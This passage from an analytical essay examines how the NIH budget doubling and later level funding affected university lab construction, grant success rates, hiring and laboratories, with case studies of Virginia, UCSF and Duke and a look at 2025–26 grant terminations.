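Suppose one university has a million square feet of laboratories and $250 million in NIH funding, and another has the same space but only $100 million. The first has 4,000 square feet per million dollars and the second has 10,000. Together they have about 5,700, the national figure for 2011. By the paper's norm, the two have too little space overall, but the second has 43% more than it needs.

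Bienenstock and colleagues acknowledged that some institutions might have overbuilt, since medical schools with very different records of winning NIH grants had all put up laboratories during the doubling and just after it. Many newly founded medical schools had also advertised state-of-the-art research facilities. They argued that if these schools were left out, the rest would have even less space relative to their funding, so limiting reimbursement would be still less wise.

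Their arithmetic is right, but it also supports part of the critics' case. Scientists in a crowded laboratory in one city cannot easily use an empty floor in another, so the country could pay for too much space in some places and still have too little elsewhere. The University of Virginia, for example, ended up with unused research space. A reimbursement rule that treats universities with spare space the same as those that are short of it will encourage building at both.

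The evidence on which schools lost out does not match Stephan's prediction well. Noble, Ten Eyck and colleagues (2020), in *NIH funding trends to US medical schools from 2009 to 2018*, compared schools by past funding, public or private ownership, and region. Only region made a significant difference. Schools in the West gained about 34% in purchasing power on average, while those in the Northeast and the South each lost more than 6%. The study begins six years after the doubling ended, so lower-ranked schools may have suffered earlier. Even so, it shows that two schools with similar buildings could have very different incomes to pay for them.

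### Whether the laboratories filled up

NSF's totals cannot show whether universities used all their new space, because assignable space, as Gibbons defines it, includes rooms that are available but not in use. *Research Lab Space Productivity at U.S. Medical Schools* (2022) gives AAMC's more detailed figures on medical school laboratories, the scientists in them and their spending.

Most of the 110% increase in laboratory space that AAMC reported between 2007 and 2014 probably came from more schools answering its survey, not from a second, even larger boom. Each year, AAMC left out schools with missing answers, so the group of schools kept changing. NSF counted all research space in medical schools and found an increase of only 11% between 2007 and 2013. AAMC's reported total started at about 14 million square feet in 2007 and fell by 12% between 2014 and 2020.

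Space per scientist is a safer measure than total space, because a school that joins the survey adds both space and scientists. AAMC's figures imply about 550 square feet of laboratory per principal investigator in 2007, about 730 in 2009 and about 580 in 2020. This pattern would fit schools opening buildings before they had enough scientists to fill them, then gradually moving more people in. But construction alone can't explain the rise between 2007 and 2009, because NSF found only 1% more medical school space over those two years. Changes in which schools answered must have contributed. The later fall is more gradual, and AAMC also interprets it as more investigators sharing less space.

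More scientists did not bring in much more money per square foot. Direct spending from grants and contracts rose from $297 per square foot in 2007 to $383 in 2020, an increase of 3% after AAMC adjusted for consumer prices. Spending fell relative to research prices, which had risen by about 32% by 2018, while unadjusted spending rose by only 29% through 2020. Schools seem to have filled their laboratories with investigators who each had less to spend than at the height of the stimulus in 2011. These laboratories are in use, but they may not bring in as much money as the universities expected when they borrowed.

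Universities also built less. They started 2.5 million square feet of biomedical space in 2014–15, compared with 6.5 million ten years earlier, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *New construction of science and engineering research space in academic institutions*. Between 2015 and 2023, their biomedical space grew by 6%, while NIH's budget grew by 27% in real terms. As a result, space per NIH dollar had fallen most of the way back to its 1998 level by 2023, about 20 years after the doubling ended.

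In NSF's 2023 survey, universities reported plans to expand again. They expected to start $9.7 billion of construction in the biological and health sciences in 2024 and 2025, more than three times what they had started in the previous two years. Across all fields, they planned more new research space than at any time since 2008–09. NSF published these plans in December 2024, two months before NIH announced its 15% limit on indirect costs.

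## Why level funding after 2003 acted like a cut

NIH's budget was 5% larger in 2006 than in 2003, but NIH funded 20% fewer new R01 projects. Across all its project grants, the success rate fell from about 30% to about 20%. Research prices rose faster than the budget, but buying power fell only about 7%. Most of the decline in new projects and success rates came from the way NIH commits money in advance and from the growing number of applications.

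### Grants that commit future budgets

Suppose every NIH grant lasts four years and costs one unit a year. With a steady budget of 100, NIH spends 75 on grants from the previous three years and has 25 left for new awards. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz (2012), in *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels*, used this model to examine the doubling. If *B* is the budget and *F* is the number of new awards, then in year *y*:

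*F*(*y*) = *B*(*y*) − [*F*(*y* − 1) + *F*(*y* − 2) + *F*(*y* − 3)]

The table shows what happens if the budget grows by 15% a year for five years and then stays level.

| Year | Budget | Committed to earlier grants | New awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Growth, year 1 | 115 | 75 | 40 |
| Growth, year 2 | 132 | 90 | 42 |
| Growth, year 3 | 152 | 107 | 45 |
| Growth, year 4 | 175 | 127 | 48 |
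| Growth, year 5 | 201 | 135 | 66 |
| Level, year 1 | 201 | 159 | 42 |
| Level, year 2 | 201 | 156 | 45 |
| Level, year 3 | 201 | 153 | 48 |
| Level, year 4 | 201 | 135 | 66 |

New awards fall by 36% in the first year of level funding, even though the budget does not fall. In the last year of growth, NIH can replace the 40 grants that end and use the budget increase to fund another 26, for a total of 66 new awards. The next year, 42 grants end and the budget does not increase, so NIH can make only 42 new awards. New awards recover in the fourth year of level funding, when those 66 grants end, and the cycle then repeats.

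Larson and colleagues call the general result the Rule of Four. If the budget has been steady and grants last four years on average, a budget change of *X*% changes the money for new awards by 4*X*%. If grants average five years, the change is 5*X*%. Before the 2013 sequester, they expected a 7.8% cut, which would have removed 31% of the money for new awards. By the same rule, the actual cut of about 5% would have removed about 20%.

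Congress could have doubled the budget in five years without causing a drop in new awards at the end. In the best schedule Larson and colleagues found, the budget rises from 100 to 110, 135, 160, 185 and 200. New awards reach 50 in the second year and stay there, because a budget of 200 can support 50 new awards a year indefinitely. This schedule would have required Congress to settle the later budgets in advance. J. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus argued that NIH needed a gradual return to ordinary increases so that it would have enough uncommitted money for new grants. They made this argument in a 2006 editorial, reprinted in UCSF's *NIH wrongly blamed for reduced success rate of grant applications* (2006).

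The actual decline was slower than the one in the table. New R01 awards fell from 4,526 in 2003 to 3,612 in 2006, and renewals fell by 16% (Freeman and Van Reenen, *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, 2009). NIH's spending on new awards of all kinds still grew by 2% in 2004, then fell by 5% in 2005.

One reason is that the money for project grants grew at a different rate from NIH's total budget. It rose by only 9% in 2003, when the total rose by 16.5%, and by another 7% in 2004, according to NIH (2006). With NIH's figures for project grants, the model gives about 53 new awards in 2003, 54 in 2004, 47 in 2005 and 41 in 2006. This 23% fall over three years is close to the actual 20% fall in new R01s. The match is partly luck, since the model ignores changes in the size and length of grants, and the 2006 amount is an estimate.

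NIH also limited the fall in new awards by cutting existing grants, by 2.35% in 2006 according to Zerhouni. In a steady year of the model, a cut of that size would pay for 7% more new awards. Zerhouni expected some relief as the large group of grants from 2003 ended, and new R01 awards did rise by 10% in 2007.

The total number of research grants rose only slightly, from 46,081 in 2003 to 46,797 in 2006. The leaders of three NIH institutes wrote in *Research Funding* that they were funding more grants than ever, even as applicants' chances fell. Level funding mostly hurt scientists who needed a new grant, while those in the middle of one were mostly safe.

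NIH's recent move towards paying for grants in full upfront has reduced new awards in a similar way. In the model, if NIH spends half of its 25 units for new awards on instalments and half on full payments, it can start about 16 grants instead of 25, a fall of 38%. The number of new and renewed project grants fell by 40% in 2025. The number of researchers winning R01s fell from 7,720 to 5,885, and NIH's leaders acknowledged that the policy had probably helped reduce the number of early-career winners, according to *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* from AONL, an association of nurse leaders. In the model, most of this loss is temporary because grants that NIH has already paid for need no money from later budgets.

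### Hiring that depends on growth

A university that receives more research money hires more scientists, but once it has them, it only needs to replace those who leave. Its hiring therefore depends on how fast funding is growing. Freeman and Van Reenen took this argument from the accelerator model, which economists use to explain why companies' investment rises and falls more sharply than their sales. If *K* is the number of scientists, *I* is the number hired in a year and *δ* is the share who leave each year, then:

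*K*(*t*) = *I*(*t*) + (1 − *δ*) × *K*(*t* − 1)

Suppose universities employ 1,000 scientists and 5% leave each year, so they hire 50 a year to stay the same size. Funding then grows by 10% a year for five years, close to the real growth of NIH's budget during the doubling, and the number of scientists grows at the same rate. Universities hire 150 people in the first year and 220 in the fifth. When growth stops, they need only about 80 a year. Hiring falls by 63%, although no university has dismissed anyone and there are still more openings than before the growth began. Students who chose a scientific career near the end of the growth would graduate into this smaller job market.

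Freeman and Van Reenen also argue that gradual expansion is cheaper. Expansion has adjustment costs, such as recruiting and training staff, installing equipment and disrupting existing laboratories. They assume these costs are convex, meaning that they rise more than in proportion to the speed of expansion, so building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. For example, if the yearly cost in arbitrary units is the square of the number of scientists added that year, adding 600 scientists evenly over five years costs 5 × 120² = 72,000 units. Adding them over ten years costs 10 × 60² = 36,000 units, half as much.

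They relied on earlier studies that found higher adjustment costs for research than for other kinds of investment, and did not measure these costs for the NIH doubling. They also assumed that the aim was to permanently increase the number of working scientists, and that this number would rise and fall with funding.

The case for gradual growth would be weaker if most of the costs were fixed and irreversible, because spreading them out would save nothing. Freeman and Van Reenen think this is unlikely for the country as a whole. It is more plausible for a single university, which can't usefully build a tenth of a laboratory each year. Early results may also be worth more than later ones if other scientists can build on them. Freeman and Van Reenen accept this, but argue that such gains must eventually shrink while the costs of rapid growth keep rising.

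When few scientists are available, extra money raises their pay instead of their number. This happened after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, when American universities recruited mostly at home. By the time of the doubling, they could recruit abroad, so more money brought in more scientists.

Even so, the workforce grew much more slowly than NIH's budget. During the doubling, the number of senior life-science faculty rose by 13% and the number of biology postdocs by 18%, while the budget rose by 66% in real terms. Some of the money went into larger grants and second grants for researchers who already had one. The example above therefore exaggerates the hiring boom, and probably the drop that followed.

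### More applicants and more applications

The next table gives NIH's counts of new and renewed project grants. The last column shows NIH's average spending per research grant each year, calculated from figures in Freeman and Van Reenen. This average also covers research centres and grants from earlier years. The 2006 counts are forecasts that Zerhouni published in November of that year.

| Fiscal year | Applicants | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Average grant per year |
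|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 19,744 | 24,151 | 7,518 | 31.1% | $291,000 |
| 1999 | 21,249 | 26,408 | 8,556 | 32.4% | $313,000 |
| 2000 | 22,198 | 27,798 | 8,765 | 31.5% | $339,000 |
| 2001 | 22,584 | 28,368 | 9,098 | 32.1% | $367,000 |
| 2002 | 23,748 | 30,068 | 9,396 | 31.2% | $387,000 |
| 2003 | 26,583 | 34,710 | 10,393 | 29.9% | $401,000 |
| 2004 | 30,221 | 40,861 | 10,052 | 24.6% | $413,000 |
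| 2005 | 31,791 | 43,069 | 9,599 | 22.3% | $427,000 |
| 2006 | about 34,000 | over 46,000 | no data | about 20% | $431,000 |

Awards and applications grew at similar rates during the doubling, so the success rate hardly changed. Applications then rose by 15% in 2003 and 18% in 2004. The 2003 jump came while the budget was still growing quickly, so falling success rates can't have caused it. Zerhouni attributed the surge to university expansion since 1999, which took several years to produce applications because universities first had to build laboratories and train scientists. Ruiz Bravo (2006), NIH's deputy director for outside research, gave the same explanation in a response to a critical editorial.

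Something similar happened at NIH in the 1950s. Its budget grew several times over, and the number of proposals its panels reviewed nearly tripled, from 2,750 to 7,975. Approval rates fell from 65% to just over 50%, according to Stephan, although NIH was also being more selective to show Congress that it funded only good research.

Larger grants used up part of the new money. The average grant grew 38% between 1998 and 2003, or about 17% after adjusting for research prices. If NIH had kept grants at their 1998 size in real terms, the same money would have paid for about 17% more of them in 2003. After 2003, grants did not keep up with inflation. Freeman and Van Reenen write that NIH maintained the real value of its awards between 2003 and 2006, but in their own table the average new R01 rose only 4%, while research prices rose about 13%.

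As success rates fell, scientists had to revise and resubmit their proposals more often. In 2003, 17% of first attempts at a new R01 succeeded, but by 2006 only 8% did. Scientists who won funding had submitted an average of 1.7 versions of their proposal in 2003 and 2.0 in 2006. A revision could delay a project by about a year.

Freeman and Van Reenen use a simple model to explain why fewer awards can lead to more applications. In the model, a scientist wants one grant, worth *V*. Each proposal takes effort worth *c* to write and has a probability *p* of success. A second proposal helps only if the first fails, so it adds *p*(1 − *p*)*V* to the scientist's expected gain and is worth writing if that is more than *c*.

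If a grant is worth ten times the effort of writing a proposal, a second proposal is worthwhile when each proposal's chance of success is between about 11% and 89%. A leading scientist with a 90% chance would write one proposal, but two if the chance fell to 70%. Below 10%, even one proposal is not worth the effort. Applications can therefore rise for a while as success rates fall, until enough scientists stop applying.

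### How much each cause contributed

The number of applications depends on how many people apply and how often, so NIH's counts give a rough estimate of how much each contributed to the fall in the success rate between 2003 and 2005. The table uses the logarithm of each change so that the shares add up to 100%.

| Share of the fall in the success rate, 2003–05 | All project grants | R01s |
|---|---|---|
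| More applicants | 61% | 43% |
| More applications per applicant | 12% | 8% |
| Fewer awards | 27% | 49% |

*NIH at the Crossroads*, a 2006 presentation by Zerhouni, attributed about 80% of the fall to increased demand and about 20% to inflation and the higher cost of grants. The figures for all project grants roughly match this split, but those for R01s do not, because the loss of R01 awards mattered about as much as the growth in applications. By 2006, lost awards accounted for 55% of the R01 fall since 2003.

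The two columns differ because demand grew fastest for other project grants, a category that includes small and exploratory ones. Applications for these rose from 4,112 in 1998 to 14,646 in 2005, accounting for more than half of the total increase. NIH had also more than doubled its spending on them, so some scientists may have applied because of the new opportunities rather than because their universities had expanded.

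The number of new awards fell both because NIH spent less on them and because each one cost more. By Larson and colleagues' figures, NIH spent about 3% less on new awards in 2005 than in 2003. Given how far the number of awards fell, the average award must have cost about 5% more. For all project grants, lower spending explains roughly 11% of the fall in the success rate, and the higher cost of each award explains 16%. Research prices rose by more than 7% over those two years, so inflation can account for all of the higher cost.

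Resubmission probably mattered more than the 12% in the table suggests. If a scientist resubmits a proposal in a later fiscal year, NIH counts them as an applicant in both years. A scientist who used to apply every four years might apply every year until a proposal succeeded, which would raise the number of applicants even if no university had hired anyone.

The records of R01 applicants suggest that this effect was large. Between 2003 and 2006, the yearly number of first-time applicants rose by 800, while the number who had already held an NIH grant rose by 2,119. Some of these experienced applicants had won their first grants during the doubling, so the expansion explains part of their increase. But the figures do not fit Zerhouni's claim that new scientists caused most of the growth in demand, at least for R01s. Added capacity probably caused less than 61% of the fall for all grants and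 less than 43% for R01s, though it is impossible to tell from NIH's counts how much less.

The number of applicants eventually stopped rising, but it did not return to its level before the surge. *Too Many Applicants, Not Enough Money*, by Luiggi, reports around 32,000 applicants in 2011, about the same as in 2005.

### Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers

Universities admitted 23% more doctoral students in biomedical science over the five years of the doubling, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*. Many of these students finished their degrees after the growth had ended. Earlier research cited in the study found that interest in doctoral programmes depends on the job market when students enrol, not when they graduate.

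Permanent posts were already scarce before the doubling. The number of postdoctoral researchers per 100 tenured life scientists rose from 54 in 1987 to 77 in 1999. About three-quarters of postdoctoral researchers found academic jobs in the 1970s, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected only 20% to 30% of the larger group in the 2000s to find academic research posts. Much of the growth in postdoctoral numbers during the doubling came from researchers born abroad, about half of whom had also earned their doctorates outside the United States.

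*Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* compared surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003 and found that postdoctoral researchers stayed in their posts longer as funding grew, without publishing more on average. American citizens stayed longer and published about as much as before. Foreign researchers with permanent residence published more but did not stay longer. Other changes in the job market between the surveys could explain part of the difference.

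The scientists who did reach independent posts found it harder to win a first grant. The success rate for first-time R01 applicants fell from 20.5% in 2003 to 14.7% in 2006, and the number of awards they received fell by 20%. Awards to previously funded scientists fell by nearly as much, 18%, even though NIH was trying to protect newcomers.

Alberts and colleagues counted more than 40,000 postdoctoral researchers in 2014 and said the number was still growing rapidly. They argued that poor job prospects did not reduce the number of trainees as they would in most professions, partly because US research posts still attracted people from countries with fewer opportunities.

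Training also takes so long that the workforce may recover slowly from a temporary cut. *The Aftershock*, a computer simulation of NIH funding up to 2050, compares level funding with a 40% cut that is either permanent or reversed after four years. In its preliminary results, the academic workforce remains smaller than under level funding even after the money returns.

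## Who paid when grants fell short, and what the expansion produced

About 3,500 scientists, or 16% of those who held an R01 in 2012, had lost it by the following year, according to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *US science suffering from booms and busts in funding* (2014). Automatic budget cuts made 2013 an unusually bad year, and some of these scientists probably won new grants later. In the meantime, their staff had to be paid from other funds or dismissed.

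### What happened to a laboratory

Robert Waterland, who studied childhood obesity at Baylor College of Medicine, lost his NIH grant in 2012. By September 2014 he had applied for eight grants without success, and he expected to lay off some of his staff if he did not win one within a year. Dan Burke, a biochemist at the University of Virginia, had held NIH funding continuously since 1987. When it ended, he laid off his laboratory staff and planned to close the laboratory.

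The staff usually lost their income first because the grant had paid all of it. Some scientists used their own money to delay this. *Researchers decry flat NIH budgets, fear delays in treatment advances* (Trapp, 2007) describes Susan Gerbi of Brown University, who kept the world's only collection of a fungus fly used to study how DNA copies itself. The collection cost $100,000 a year to maintain. After two years without federal funding, Gerbi was paying some of the laboratory's bills and had taken out a $1 million life insurance policy for the flies. She lacked funding partly because of the level budget and partly because cancer had kept her from publishing, which weakened her applications. A later grant could not have replaced the collection if it had died out.

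Some universities offered bridge funding. According to The Duke Chronicle, Duke's medical school began in early 2007 to give up to $100,000 to researchers whose proposals NIH had rejected, choosing those who seemed most likely to succeed when they resubmitted. The maximum was about a quarter of what a typical NIH grant paid in a year, and a resubmission could take about a year, so a laboratory would have had to shrink even with the full amount.

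Harris, an NPR reporter, noted in 2014 that scientists who lost their grants could also lose much of their salaries. A university could then give the laboratory to someone else, but only if another of its scientists had a grant and needed the space. Waterland said his building's hallway was starting to feel like a ghost town. Koizumi, of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, told The Daily Pennsylvanian in 2007, "You have to fill the lab space once you build it," and added that universities were financing many of these projects with debt.

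Scientists who did not depend on grants were also affected. NIH had closed at least 50 of its own laboratories, about 5% of the total, by 2007, according to Trapp. Freeman and Van Reenen reported in Issues in Science and Technology that NIH had cut the number of its own principal investigators by 9%.

### Students, hospitals and other departments

Universities covered the rest of the shortfall with money from other sources. They were already paying a growing share of their research costs before the doubling. Ehrenberg and colleagues found that this share rose across 228 universities from 11.2% in 1970–71 to 20.7% in 1999–2000.

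To find out who bore this cost, they followed the same universities from 1976–77 to 1997–98. They compared changes in each university's own research spending with changes in class size, professors' pay and tuition, while controlling for gifts, endowment, state funding and the share of graduate students.

| Effect of the rise in universities' own research spending | Private universities | Public universities |
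|---|---|---|
| Own research spending per professor (1998 dollars) | $7,700 to $17,500 | $7,600 to $31,300 |
| Extra students per professor | about 0.5 | about 0.3 |
| Extra yearly tuition | $165 to $945 | no clear effect |

At a university with 10,000 students and 1,000 professors, an increase of half a student per professor would require leaving about 48 professorships empty or admitting 500 more students. Universities also replaced some professors with lecturers. The effect on class size was clearest at the universities with the most outside research funding, and the effect on tuition was largest at less research-intensive private universities.

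Ehrenberg and colleagues were surprised that the effects were so small. They preferred the lower tuition estimate, which is less than 1% of the $20,000 or more that selective private universities charged in 1998. Professors' pay rose with research spending, possibly because universities were recruiting expensive scientists.

The data end just before the doubling, so they don't cover the grant shortfalls after 2003. They also describe universities that mostly chose to spend more on research. A university that suddenly has to cover salaries and debt may have less time to spread the cost and might cut more sharply.

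Stephan expected some universities to take money from other departments. Earlier work by Ehrenberg and colleagues found little sign of this in the arts and sciences colleges of leading private universities, where scientists' share of faculty posts and salaries did not grow over 20 years. They could not rule out that engineering and medical schools had taken posts from the rest of the university, or that scientists had received money that would otherwise have paid for teaching assistants or travel in the humanities.

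Hospitals and donors also contributed. Rochester covered its losses on new scientists from its endowment and fundraising, and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used reserves from its medical centre to help pay for new buildings. At Brown, the average start-up package promised to a new biologist doubled within a few years. Brown University (2008) attributed this largely to the difficulty of winning a first NIH grant. Universities were therefore spending more on new scientists who had become less likely to bring in money.

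### The University of Virginia

Between 2007 and 2013 the University of Virginia expanded its biomedical laboratories from 233,000 to 416,000 square feet, a 79% increase that news reports called a doubling. Universities nationally added 16% over the same six years. NIH's budget had been level for four years when Virginia's expansion began.

The University of Virginia planned two new buildings to house another 700 scientists and technicians. The Carter-Harrison Research Building, which opened in January 2011, may have been one of them. It had 102,000 square feet for nearly 240 people in about 60 research teams, according to UVA Health's *UVA dedicates new Carter-Harrison Research Building* (2011). The university put the cost at $70.7 million, or about $1.2 million per team. If it had borrowed the whole amount at 5% over 30 years, it would pay $4.6 million a year until about 2041.

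The university expected its scientists' grants to pay for part of the expansion. Instead, its NIH funding fell from a peak of $159 million in 2005 to $110 million in 2013, a 46% drop after adjusting for inflation in research prices. NIH's budget fell by 20% in real terms over those years, so the university also lost ground to its competitors. About 30 of its scientists lost their R01 grants between 2012 and 2013.

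If the university received the medical school average of 46 cents in indirect costs for each dollar of direct costs, roughly $34 million of the missing $49 million a year would have paid for staff, supplies and equipment, and the other $15 million for buildings and administration. The university could cut much of the direct spending by dismissing people, but it still had to maintain the buildings.

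In 2013 it eliminated more than 300 jobs, many held by highly skilled workers. Scientists made little use of its new facilities for small animals and dangerous germs, which are harder to reassign to another department than ordinary laboratories. Burke called the institutions "hogs to the trough" and blamed them for hiring and building as if the growth would continue.

The university also raised tuition, partly because the state now provided only 10% of its funding. Tom Skalak, its vice president for research, defended using tuition to help pay for laboratories, saying that undergraduates could learn by working in them. His argument is reasonable for the students who worked in the laboratories, but the others also paid the higher tuition.

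Skalak told NPR that Virginia's overbuilding had been "extremely moderate" compared with that of larger institutions and some big private medical centres. Some institutions did lose more money. Baylor's annual NIH funding fell by $68 million, from $252 million in 2002 to $184 million in 2013, but this was a 27% fall, compared with Virginia's 31%. The Cancer Letter's *How Elite Institutions were Affected By a Decade of Constricted Funding* (2014) also found that the decade after the doubling hurt some institutions more than others. Skalak may have been right that other institutions had more empty space, but Virginia lost a large share of its funding, and its laboratories had grown unusually fast.

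#### The recovery

Virginia's medical school later won much more NIH money. The table combines figures from the Augusta Free Press and The Cavalier Daily's *School of Medicine increases its NIH research funding amid competitive landscape* (2026). These figures cover only the medical school, so they cannot be compared with the university's totals above.

| Fiscal year | NIH funding to the medical school ($ million) | In 2024 dollars, research prices ($ million) |
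|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 82.3 | 169 |
| 2015 | 101.2 | 130 |
| 2018 | 120.9 | 145 |
| 2024 | 168.9 | 169 |
| 2025 | 203.3 | 198 |

In 2015 the school's NIH money bought 23% less research than in 2000. By then the school had begun concentrating on seven fields, including cancer and neuroscience, and hiring for them. After a record year in 2019, its dean, David Wilkes, said its main difficulty might now be finding enough laboratory space (The Cavalier Daily, 2020). The buildings that had seemed too large in 2014 were apparently filling up, but this took much of a decade, and NIH's budget had started growing again in 2016.

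The university is now building the Manning Institute of Biotechnology, due to open in 2027. This time it started with a $100 million gift. It began recruiting about four years before the planned opening and put the new researchers in existing buildings, according to Virginia Business. It expects to hire about 100 scientists and planned 30,000 to 40,000 square feet of laboratories. If grants fall short again, the university will have a smaller building to fill and may have less debt to repay.

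### Campuses that did better

UCSF built far more than Virginia and fared well. In the 1990s it was so crowded that faculty had turned custodial closets into offices, according to UCSF (2013). Near the end of the decade it was given 43 acres at Mission Bay, a former railway district. The land was worth more than $170 million, according to UCSF's ten-year history of the campus. The first building opened in early 2003 and within six months held 900 people in 60 laboratories. Four more buildings were under construction. The first phase had a budget of $800 million, and UCSF (2003) called it the largest university biomedical expansion in the country.

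UCSF raised $1.67 billion in a campaign that ended in 2005, some of it for Mission Bay (UCSF, 2005). It also borrowed, and used medical centre reserves, campus money and state funds. In the decade to about 2010, it approved $3.7 billion in projects. In its next capital plan, from the University of California, UCSF was more cautious about how to pay for future buildings because of these commitments and the recession. In 2016 its schools of medicine, dentistry, nursing and pharmacy led the country in NIH funding for the third year in a row (MASS Design Group, 2017).

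Several things made this expansion safer than Virginia's. UCSF already had scientists who needed the space, did not have to buy the land, and received large gifts. Its first building also opened eight years before Carter-Harrison, while NIH's budget was still growing. But UCSF was one of the most successful applicants for NIH grants before it built anything at Mission Bay, so it might have filled its laboratories even with riskier financing. A less successful university could have struggled despite getting free land.

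Duke's NIH grants also rose, from $350 million in 2005 to $388 million in 2006, moving it from fifth place in the country to second. NIH's budget did not grow that year, so most of this gain must have come at other institutions' expense. Duke's Clinical Research Institute also took on more work for companies, whose share of its research funding rose from half to about 60% in the three or four years to 2008. Companies tend to pay less for overhead than NIH does, so this work could save jobs more easily than it could pay for buildings.

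Some of Duke's scientists still struggled. Kristin Newby, a heart researcher, won an NIH award for young scientists in 1998, when the doubling began. Ten years later, after NIH had turned down several of her proposals, she relied mainly on private funding.

### What the extra money produced

The doubling did not produce a visible surge in scientific papers. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a 2007 analysis in The Scientist by Frederick Sachs, who found that the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing steadily after 1999 but did not accelerate rapidly. They also cite National Science Foundation data showing that from 1995 to 2005, biology and medicine received a growing share of the country's basic research budget, but their share of its scientific articles did not increase.

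This comparison came too early to measure much of what the doubling paid for. A five-year grant awarded in 2003 ran until 2008, and its last papers would have appeared after that. Many of the new buildings had not yet opened. Counting papers also gives a minor result the same weight as a major discovery, and doesn't show how many papers there would have been without the extra money. The comparison therefore can't show that the doubling was a waste. But if the money had quickly made American biomedical research much more productive, some of the increase should have been visible by 2005.

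Freeman and Van Reenen thought the data were consistent with a more gradual budget increase achieving more, but acknowledged that this was hard to establish. The number of scientists had grown much more slowly than the budget, so nobody should have expected papers to increase by two-thirds.

The shortage of grants after the doubling may have affected what scientists chose to study. Stephan said that researchers were becoming more conservative to improve their chances, and medical schools complained that NIH's reviewers preferred safe projects. Alan Schneyer, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, had found genetically modified mice with unusually many insulin-producing cells, which suggested a new approach to diabetes. He could not get a grant to study them and thought the reviewers considered the project too risky. Schneyer had been rejected and the medical schools were lobbying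 for a larger budget, so neither was a neutral judge. Still, a reviewer who can fund only one proposal in five has less room for projects that may fail.

Later successes are hard to credit to the expansion. Researchers at the University of Virginia spent about a decade developing an artificial pancreas for type 1 diabetes, which American regulators approved in 2019. NIH awarded the team more than $12 million in 2016 for clinical trials. But the team's leader, Boris Kovatchev, joined the university in the early 1990s and began his diabetes research before 2000. NIH's long support clearly mattered, but the new buildings and the hiring boom may not have. The grants that Rochester's recruits won are easier to credit to the expansion, but they show how much funding the recruits raised, not what their research produced.

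### Grant terminations and delays in 2025 and 2026

After 2003 NIH trimmed its existing grants slightly but rarely cancelled them. Between 2012 and early 2025 it terminated fewer than five because recipients had violated the terms, according to ProPublica. A laboratory with a three-year grant could therefore expect about three years of money even when NIH's budget was flat. Under the second Trump administration, laboratories could no longer safely assume this.

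By 4 June 2025 NIH had terminated 2,282 grants worth $3.79 billion, according to an AAMC analysis reported in Fierce Healthcare's *NIH grant cuts have pulled $2B from medical schools, academic hospitals*. Medical schools and hospitals had held about half of these grants, including 452 for training researchers. The terminations ended at least 160 active clinical trials. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* counted more than 3,800 NIH and National Science Foundation grants terminated or frozen that year, with about $3 billion left unspent. The dollar figures probably measure different things, since a grant's full value includes money the university has already spent.

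The government can also deliberately cut one university's funding. At the end of July 2025 it suspended $584 million in research grants to the University of California, Los Angeles. A year later, researchers there still described funding delays and damaged careers, according to the Daily Bruin's *One year after $584 million federal funding freeze, UCLA research still recovering* (2026).

A university can prepare for failed renewals by holding many grants. Suppose it has 100, and 25 come up for renewal each year with an even chance of success. If the decisions are independent, it will lose 12 or 13 in an average year, and 19 or more less than once in a hundred years. Holding many grants is less reliable protection when the budget is level, because everyone's chances fall together. A suspension like the one in Los Angeles can stop most of a university's grants on the same day, however many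 it holds.

#### Money that arrived late

In fiscal 2025 and 2026 NIH often committed its money late. A shutdown closed much of the government from 1 October to 11 November 2025. By the end of November NIH had committed about 5% as much as it had by that point in the two previous years, according to AAMC. It committed $6.6 billion in August 2026 alone, and had spent all $35.2 billion by the end of the fiscal year.

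In April NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, had told a House committee that this would happen and that scientists should not "pay attention to the hype", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He was right about the total, but universities had to decide in the spring how many people to hire and how many graduate students to admit. At the end of March, NIH had awarded 54% fewer new and renewed grants than at the same point in 2024. The gap was 2% by the end of September, but by then a university that had admitted fewer students because of the spring figures could not reverse that decision.

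Total grants fell 12% between 2024 and 2026. New and renewed grants had nearly recovered by then, so almost all of the fall was in continuing grants, which went from about 48,000 to 41,000. Terminations and the small number of new grants in 2025 explain part of this. Another part may only reflect NIH's move towards paying for grants in full at the start, since those grants do not need a new award each year. The fall in the total therefore probably overstates the loss of research. Kim (2026), in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*, warns of the opposite mistake of assuming from NIH's steady budget that little has changed.

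#### How universities responded

Johns Hopkins laid off about 110 employees in June 2026, citing cuts to federal research funding (Weaver, 2026, *Johns Hopkins University lays off 110 workers after losing some federal funding*). Harvard had a hiring freeze in May (Michigan Public, 2026, *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science*). The University of Washington, which received $1.4 billion in federal funding the year before, had trouble attracting and keeping graduate students (OPB, 2026, *UW struggles to see medical research through as Trump administration guts funding*). Outside medicine, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute let go of 10% of its staff, citing its reliance on federal money (Franklin, 2026, *Timeline*).

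The effects varied widely between medical schools. The Cavalier Daily compared NIH funding at six of them:

| Medical school | 2024 ($ million) | 2025 ($ million) | Change in 2025 | Change since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 168.9 | 203.3 | +20.4% | +37.1% |
| Duke | 454.9 | 514.5 | +13.1% | −15.4% |
| North Carolina | 349.0 | 353.0 | +1.1% | +1.5% |
| Maryland | 167.8 | 165.0 | −1.7% | −18.4% |
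| Northwestern | 414.1 | 384.8 | −7.1% | +7.9% |
| New York University | 490.2 | 438.0 | −10.7% | −45.9% |

Virginia supplied these figures and may have chosen schools that made its own growth look good. Even so, they show that a school can gain or lose a large share of its NIH income while the national budget barely changes. A school's total can also hide problems for individual scientists. North Carolina's total rose slightly, but *The New Federal Funding Problem* (Hartman, 2026) describes researchers there in limbo as new grants became scarcer.

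Some of the increases may also be temporary. When NIH pays for a four-year project entirely upfront, the whole amount can count towards the school's total for that year, but the money has to last all four years. A school that hires more people because its total rose could run short in the later years, even if NIH cancels nothing.

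## How AI safety research groups are funded, compared with medical schools

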